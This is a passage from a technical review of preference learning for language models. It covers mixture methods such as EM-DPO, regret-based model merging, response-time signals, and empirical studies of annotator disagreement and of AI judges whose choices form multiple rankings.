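If the data include annotator IDs, a developer could give them to the reward model as an extra input, as Dumoulin and colleagues suggest, or use facts such as age and location if they predict people's tastes. In principle, enough varied comparisons from one person can identify that person's weights. But Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has a great many features. Sorting people into a few groups pools data from people with similar tastes.

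Chidambaram and colleagues' method, EM-DPO, combines DPO with expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure for data from unknown groups. The developer chooses a number of groups K and trains one language model for each. The method needs to know which labels came from the same person, but not which group the person belongs to. It has three steps:

1. Weigh each annotator's membership. For each group, multiply the group's estimated share of the population by the probabilities that its model gives to all of the annotator's choices. Then scale the results to add up to one.
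2. Update the groups. Each group's new share is its average membership, and each group's model trains with DPO on everyone's labels, weighted by membership.
3. Repeat both steps with the new models and shares.

In symbols, annotator i's membership in group k is

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j \text{ of annotator } i)}{\sum_{l} \eta_l \prod_j P_l(\text{choice } j \text{ of annotator } i)}$$

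where η_k is the group's share and P_k is the choice probability under its model. Suppose there are two equal groups, and on every pair one model gives the longer answer a 70% chance of winning and the other gives it 30%. An annotator who picks one long answer belongs to the first group with probability 70%. After five long answers in a row, the probability is 98.6%. A single label says little about membership, which is why several labels per person help so much.

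If all K models began as identical copies with equal shares, every annotator would belong equally to every group, and the models would never diverge. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore start from a rough grouping of annotators by K-means, a simple clustering method. They warn that the procedure is sensitive to the initial grouping and can get stuck at a poor solution.

### How well EM-DPO separated simulated groups

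Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method on the language model Mistral 7B. For the first test, they simulated 1,500 people from four countries, who each answered 32 survey questions with the frequencies found in real polls. EM-DPO predicted choices with an average accuracy of 73.5% across countries, compared with 73.0% for a single DPO model and 74.0% for separate models trained using the true country labels. EM-DPO produced much wider score gaps between chosen and rejected answers, but a wider gap means a more confident prediction, not necessarily a better one. The evaluation also favored EM-DPO over a single model by using whichever of its K models did best on each country's test data.

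The second test recreated the problem of opposite tastes. The options were phrases describing personality traits, such as "act wild and crazy". Thirty percent of the simulated people had one set of preferences, 30% had the exact opposite, and 40% had a third set. Each person chose once, from either two or three phrases. The table shows how often each method predicted choices correctly.

| Method | First group | Opposite group | Third group |
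|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with the true groups | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| K-means then DPO, three options | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| K-means then DPO, two options | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| One DPO model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Three-way choices improved accuracy for the two opposite groups, as the theory predicts, but it stayed far below what is possible when the groups are known. Some of the improvement may come simply from a three-way choice containing more information than a pairwise one. Among the methods without group labels, the single DPO model was the most accurate for the third group. This is expected, because the first two groups cancel out in pairwise comparisons, so the labels look as if 40% of people had the third group's tastes and everyone else picked at random.

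The developer still has to choose K, the number of groups. Chidambaram and colleagues propose testing several values on a small, diverse set of people whose preferences are known in detail. Accuracy showed no clear trend, so they relied on the score gaps, which stopped growing much after K = 4 on both datasets. But they had built the personality data from three groups, so the procedure didn't recover the true number. Each extra group also requires storing and training another language model, so memory use grows in proportion to K, and computing time grows at least as fast.

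### Merging the groups' models

A developer who doesn't know which group a new user belongs to, or who wants to release only one model, has to combine the group models into one. Chidambaram and colleagues do this by minimising the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the average score of its own best model minus the average score of the shared model, using that group's scores for both.

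Labels determine each group's scores only up to an additive constant, so they cannot identify which group has the lowest score. Shirali and colleagues reject the rule of maximising the lowest group score because it can produce different rankings from sets of scores that fit the labels equally well. Regret avoids this problem because it is a difference between two scores for the same group, so the constant cancels.

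Training starts with equal weight on every group, then alternates between two steps. First, the shared model trains with DPO for a few batches, and each annotator's labels count according to the weights of the groups the annotator probably belongs to. Then the program measures each group's regret and gives more weight to the groups with the largest regret.

On the survey data, the largest regret of any group was 1.73 with the paper's method, 3.18 with ordinary DPO and 3.54 with picking one of the group models at random each time. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. The paper describes the improvement as almost halving the regret. This is true on the survey data, where the regret is 46% lower than with ordinary DPO, but on the personality data it is only 17% lower.

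A policy with a low maximum regret doesn't necessarily keep both modes. If the scores are the logarithms of the café's densities and there is no penalty for departing from the reference model, serving only lukewarm coffee gives each annotator a regret of log(0.80/0.19), or 1.44. Serving cold half the time and hot half the time gives each a regret of half of log(0.80/0.01), or 2.19, so minimizing the maximum regret favors lukewarm. Chidambaram and colleagues also describe a version that needs less compute but can only mix the outputs of the existing group models. If those models serve only cold and only hot, this version alternates between them and keeps both modes, but has a higher regret.

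### Adapting to a new person

A new user may not fit any group in a fixed set. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) describes a single model that reads a few of a person's earlier choices and predicts the next one without retraining. The developer doesn't have to choose the number of groups, and the new person's tastes can differ from those of everyone in the training data.

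One proof shows that a model can fail to recover people's tastes from pairwise labels alone, even with unlimited examples. The model in the proof averages the feature differences of the pairs, each multiplied by a label of +1 or −1 according to the person's choice, and then multiplies the average by a fixed matrix. But the average label levels off as tastes grow stronger. If two options differ by one unit of a feature, someone with a weight of 1 on it has an average label of 0.46, and someone with a weight of 4 has an average of 0.96. A matrix that is right for the first person would estimate the second person's weight at about 2.1 instead of 4.

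Sun and colleagues present this failure as a fundamental limit of binary labels, but their theorem covers only a simplified single-layer transformer. Chidambaram and colleagues showed that, under the Luce choice rule, enough varied comparisons from one person determine that person's weights. The failure comes from the simple way the transformer uses the labels.

Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up at a rate equal to the score gap Δ, plus random noise, until it reaches a threshold. This model gives the same choice probabilities as the Luce rule. It also predicts that people decide faster when the gap is larger. If z is the label (+1 or −1) and t is the response time, then

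$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{1}{2\Delta}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

Dividing one average by the other removes the levelling off and recovers the gap. The averages must come from several people with the same tastes who answer the same question, so the proof still assumes the developer can find such people.

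Response times could also help detect separate groups when labels are anonymous. In this model, the average time depends on the size of the gap but not its direction. Two equally large camps with gaps of 2 and −2 would split their choices evenly, as would people with no preference, but the camps would take 0.19 units of time on average and the people with no preference would take 0.25.

In simulations, Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on people from two clusters of tastes and tested it on people from a third. Without response times, accuracy was 92.5% for people from the familiar clusters and 69.4% for people from the new one. Adding response times raised accuracy to 87.5% for the new cluster and lowered it slightly, to 90.5%, for the familiar ones.

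Sun and colleagues then used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, each time receiving one item at random from the pair they had picked. For people left out of training, adding response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% after 16 example choices, but only from 58.1% to 60.5% after four. The model also received each participant's earlier ratings of every food, from −10 to 10, so it started with far more information about each person than a developer usually has about a chatbot user. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times can be hard to measure reliably. With long chatbot answers, much of the response time would be spent reading.

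## What real annotator populations produce

When two people label the same pair of responses differently, they may share the same preferences and choose with some randomness, as the Luce choice rule describes. They may also belong to groups with different, stable tastes, or have no settled preference and answer only because the form requires it.

Repeating or rewording a question helps tell these cases apart, as does checking whether a person's answers to some questions predict their answers to others.

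### How often annotators split, and over what

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often annotators disagree in two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses and could call a pair a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the responses in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the higher-scored response was treated as the annotator's choice. The paper counted a pair as split if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

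A split rate of 39% doesn't require different tastes. Suppose four people have identical preferences and each picks the better response 88% of the time. Ignoring ties, the probability that they don't all agree is

$$1 - 0.88^4 - 0.12^4 \approx 40\%$$

The researchers read samples of split pairs and sorted the causes of the splits into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

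| Class | Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
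| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or degenerate text | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators come from individual taste rather than mistakes.

Their categories describe how the two responses differ, so they don't establish that annotators have stable, differing preferences. Someone torn between a thorough answer and a quick one could pick either on different days, and the split would still count as a disagreement over length. Only repeated answers from the same person could rule this out. Splits over unclear prompts may not involve taste, since the annotators might have agreed if they had read the question the same way.

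A split between a long and a short answer also doesn't show how annotators would judge a medium one. In the café example, lukewarm coffee won because each annotator clearly preferred it to the other's favourite. People who disagree about length might feel the same way about medium answers, but these pairs don't test that assumption.

### How reward models score split pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, using either the majority label for each pair or every label. They tested the models on 500 other pairs from each dataset. The models predicted similar score gaps for split pairs and agreed pairs, even after training on every label.

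The models were also too confident about ties. After training on MultiPref's majority labels, the reward model gave its preferred response an average 79% chance of winning on agreed pairs and 66% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Training on every label reduced these figures to 67% and 58%. A reward model that predicts HelpSteer2's scores directly distinguished agreed pairs, split pairs and ties somewhat better. When it was trained on combined labels, the average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.22 on split pairs and 0.86 on ties.

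The researchers then tested whether a small gap helps identify pairs on which annotators strongly disagree. With the Bradley-Terry models they trained, a split pair had a smaller gap than an agreed pair only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

This result is evidence against the idea that the population behaves like one noisy chooser. Under the Luce choice rule, a noisy chooser wavers mostly between options with similar scores, so splits should be most common where the score gap is small. But the reward models predicted only about two thirds of individual labels correctly, so their score gaps may be poor estimates of how much more annotators valued one option than the other. The definition of a split pair also excludes pairs on which no annotator had more than a slight preference, and a noisy chooser would waver most on those pairs.

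Reward models that learn a spread of scores detected splits better. On MultiPref, the bell-curve method of Siththaranjan and colleagues rated the split pair as more divided 55% of the time, but it predicted only 53% of labels correctly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues improved the method by using ties and the strength of each preference, and by allowing for similarity between the two responses. Their version rated the split pair as more divided 62% of the time and predicted 66% of labels correctly, about as many as the ordinary models.

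*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared a reward model's predictions with human estimates of how divided people would be. Three annotators read 150 pairs of responses and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. Their average estimates correlated with the model's predictions at 0.80 for the 44 prompts with a single correct answer, but at 0.57 for the 106 prompts with several. For the 34 of those 106 prompts that came from datasets not used in training, the correlation was only 0.25.

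To improve the predictions, they tried a method called reward regularisation. They had Llama-3 70B, a language model, label each training pair ten times. If k of the n labels favour one response, the pair gets a margin

$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}$$

which is 1 when all the labels agree and 0 when they split evenly. The margin enters the training loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

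When two responses have equal scores, a label with a margin of 1 pushes the scores apart about 1.5 times as hard as a label with a margin of 0. The model therefore learns larger gaps where people are likely to agree.

Regularisation raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several correct answers and left it at 0.80 for the others. With so few pairs, an improvement of this size could be due to chance. The comparison also relies on three people's guesses about a population instead of the population's own choices, and the margins rest on the assumption that variation in one language model's answers resembles disagreement between people.

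*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes a study that collected many human ratings for each response to open-ended questions. Scores from reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well for responses that people disagreed about and for responses of similar quality. The drop for similar responses is partly unavoidable, because small errors affect the ranking more when the true differences are small.

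### One estimate of persistent disagreement

Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026), in *WORLDJEN*, had seven people compare AI-generated videos from six models, with 750 pairs in all and no ties allowed. Different annotators agreed on 66.9% of pairs on average. One annotator labelled every pair twice and made the same choice both times on 673 of the 750 pairs, or 89.7%.

Persistent disagreement, which comes from stable differences between people, is twice the gap between the two disagreement rates:

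$$\tau \approx 2 \times (0.331 - 0.103) \approx 0.46$$

A value of 0 would mean that people disagree with each other no more than with themselves, and a value of 1 would mean that they split into two equal, opposing groups whose members never change their answers. On the same scale, preferences that the annotators share account for about 0.34, and inconsistency in each person's own answers accounts for the remaining 0.2.

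This estimate is very weak because it assumes everyone is as consistent as the one person who repeated the task. That person was a co-author of the study, may have remembered earlier answers, and called one video "much better" in 56.5% of comparisons, while another annotator did so in 5.2%. If a typical annotator repeated 75% of their choices, the estimate would fall to 0.16. At 66.9% it would be zero, and the seven annotators would appear to share the same preferences and differ only because of noise in their choices.

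*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports much lower consistency for chatbot answers. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68% of them. They did so in 74% of cases when they had first called a response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

The Luce choice rule predicts this pattern. If a person picks a response with probability P each time, two independent choices agree with probability P² + (1 − P)². Agreement of 74% corresponds to picking the favourite about 85% of the time, and agreement of 59% to about 71%. However, the sample is so small that the difference in agreement between strong and slight preferences could be chance.

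Self-agreement of 68% would also limit how much disagreement can be persistent. With forced choices, two people drawn at random from a population agree at least half the time on average, so τ could be at most 2 × (0.68 − 0.50) = 0.36. This limit is uncertain because the 68% comes from only 75 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

### Whether people form clusters

Even if much of the disagreement among annotators is persistent, that wouldn't show that the population has several modes, because tastes could vary continuously, as height does, with most people near the middle. To look for clusters, researchers need to know who gave each answer.

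Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants talked with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the responses from 1 to 100. The models' ranking varied with where the participants lived. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 was four places lower in the US, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts may be noise, since the ranking also varied a great deal between random samples of 100 people.

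No model was the favourite of a majority. In the US, the most popular model had a 45% chance of getting the highest rating when it appeared with three others chosen at random. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that one model can't satisfy everyone. But a population of identical people who follow the Luce choice rule would produce the same figure if the best model had 2.45 times the weight of each of the other three, because 2.45/(2.45 + 3) is about 45%.

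Better evidence of real differences comes from people who asked the same question. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed among people who asked about the same topic. Such cases are uncommon because participants wrote their own prompts.

The participants also rated how important it was to them that an AI system reflect their values. Their answers varied widely but did not split into two camps. They formed nearly a bell curve, with an average of 54 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 26.

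*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what the same 1,500 people wrote about how AI should behave. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of them requested (49%), and they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. Participants also disagreed about whether AI should act like a human and whether it should have strict guardrails.

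People who write opposite requests may belong to opposing groups, but they may not choose responses in line with what they write. Kirk and colleagues found that the importance people gave to a quality in the survey correlated only weakly with their ratings of that quality in conversations. Many people also distinguished between what AI should do by default and what it should do on request, so one person can want both kinds of behaviour.

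*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey, of 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, that offered a middle option. For each prompt, participants chose among a response from each end of a value dimension, a balanced response and a standard response from a Llama model. One dimension ran from traditional to secular values, and the other from security to self-expression. A choice from one end counted as 0, the balanced response as 0.5 and the other end as 1. Each person's score was the average of these values, excluding choices of the standard response.

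People varied widely within every country, and each country had many people in all four combinations of the two dimensions, so countries are not clusters of people with the same tastes. The overall distribution of scores had a single peak near the balanced point, which is evidence against two large, widely separated groups.

A single peak in the scores can't rule out milder splits between groups of participants. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 prompts, and the two dimensions together made up 70% of the prompts. If the dimensions had equal shares, a person's score on either one would be an average of at most about seven choices. Chance alone would then spread the scores of people with identical tastes by about 0.15 in either direction. Two equal-sized groups with average scores of 0.4 and 0.6 would therefore merge into a single peak at 0.5.

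A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous. Someone who always picks the balanced response gets this score, but so does someone who picks each end half the time and never the balanced response, like the person who likes iced and hot coffee but not lukewarm. Because the score is an average, we would need the full record of choices to distinguish the two.

Ordinary datasets may hide groups of annotators because the responses they compare are too similar. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew four responses from the same language model, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across 21 models. Asking the model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. They then used an AI judge to label training pairs according to a chosen value. Models fine-tuned on the ordinary responses expressed that value better than their original versions only about half the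 time, compared with about 70% to 90% of the time for models fine-tuned on the diverse responses.

The researchers used the same technique to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, with at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts. Both this dataset and PRISM record who gave each answer, so an analyst can test whether a person's past choices help predict new ones.

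Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ran this test. Their model gives person u's score for a response y to a prompt x as

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

Here e(x, y) is the list of numbers an existing reward model uses to represent the response. V turns this list into a few basic scores, w̄ holds the weights that everyone shares, and δ_u is the difference between person u's weights and w̄. If people have stable tastes that carry over between prompts, setting every δ_u to zero should make predictions worse.

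On data from 200 Community Alignment annotators, the shared weights predicted about 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the original reward model. Removing the personal terms changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In both datasets, weights fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than weights fitted to someone else.

The method can find individual tastes when they are strong. On artificial data with known differences between people, a person's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than another person's. Adding an artificial preference to PRISM's data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%.

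Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that weaker tastes, or tastes represented differently, could still exist. The representation comes from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, so it may have lost some of the features on which people differ. PRISM is also poorly suited to finding differences in preferences about length, because its creators told the language models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer.

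This result is compatible with persistent disagreement on individual pairs. Someone may always prefer one answer about religion for reasons that don't help predict which recipe or travel plan they will like. Repeating the religion question would show a stable difference between people, but a model of each person's general taste would capture little of it. The known tests therefore support wide variation between people, but it is still an assumption that people fall into a small number of groups with general, stable tastes.

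### Labels with no settled preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should ask whether a label reflects a preference at all before sorting people into groups. They draw on survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave almost unrelated answers, which suggested that many had no opinion to report. Slovic and others later found that people often form a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind.

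Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in PRISM. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

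The researchers examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt and response were identical. They attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, 4 to problems such as careless reading, and 1 to a real but unsettled view. These numbers don't show how common such labels are, because the sample contains only inconsistent ratings. The classification also relies on the content, so an unstable rating of a greeting counts by definition as the absence of a preference.

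An annotator's ratings can shift without changing which response they prefer. If someone rates two responses 90 and 60 on one day and 70 and 40 on another, both ratings have dropped by 20 points, but the first response still wins. A Bradley-Terry model learns only from which response wins, so both days give it the same data.

Wording affected ratings in a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version of it.

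Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. More consistent annotators rated harm about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency doesn't simply cancel out. Part of this link could come from the scale, since someone who gives every prompt the maximum rating is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains unknown whether filtering annotators this way improves reward models.

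They also discuss the reply that a richer statistical model could absorb such noise, for instance by giving each annotator a separate error rate. They accept that if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. But they object that the same 75% could come from a habit the developer would not want a model to learn, such as favouring whichever response appears first.

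### When the annotator is an AI model

Many developers now use language models as judges in place of human annotators. Using a single AI judge may not remove the problem of mixed populations, because Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that one model's choices can look like those of a group.

The researchers had seven openly available language models compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. The tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city, and the isotope with the longer half-life. They repeated each comparison with different wordings and with the options in both orders.

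The choices often formed cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. These violations of transitivity were larger than any single ranking with independent noise could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

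They then fitted a model with several rankings. On each comparison, the language model behaves as if it draws ranking k with probability π_k and then chooses according to that ranking's scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma\big(s_k(A)-s_k(B)\big)\right]$$

α_k is the probability of a random answer, as in Christiano and colleagues' correction. If α_k is zero, the formula is the same as the one for an annotator mixture, with rankings in place of people. A reward model trained on labels from such a judge could therefore learn the same kind of compromise as one trained on labels from a crowd.

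The model predicted choices on pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. Among the language models, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B used the equivalent of 4.9, close to the maximum of five the researchers allowed.

Several rankings don't necessarily mean several sets of values. City populations have correct answers, yet four of the seven models clearly needed more than one ranking to describe their answers about them. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular facts. They also note that noise shared between similar items could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings correspond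 to anything inside the models.

AI judges also tend to pick a winner where people disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a judge with a widely used prompt and found that it picked a winner for 74% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators disagreed on, compared with 73% of the pairs they agreed on. When people were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

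Chawla and colleagues fitted the same mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas and found three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the choices, favors children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favors doctors and executives over children and pregnant women, and the third has the remaining 15%. Of the studies of human choices described here, this comes closest to finding separate modes. But because the mixture describes pooled choices, it doesn't show whether the 26% come from a distinct group or from people who sometimes judge one way and sometimes the other. Distinguishing the two would require several answers from each person.
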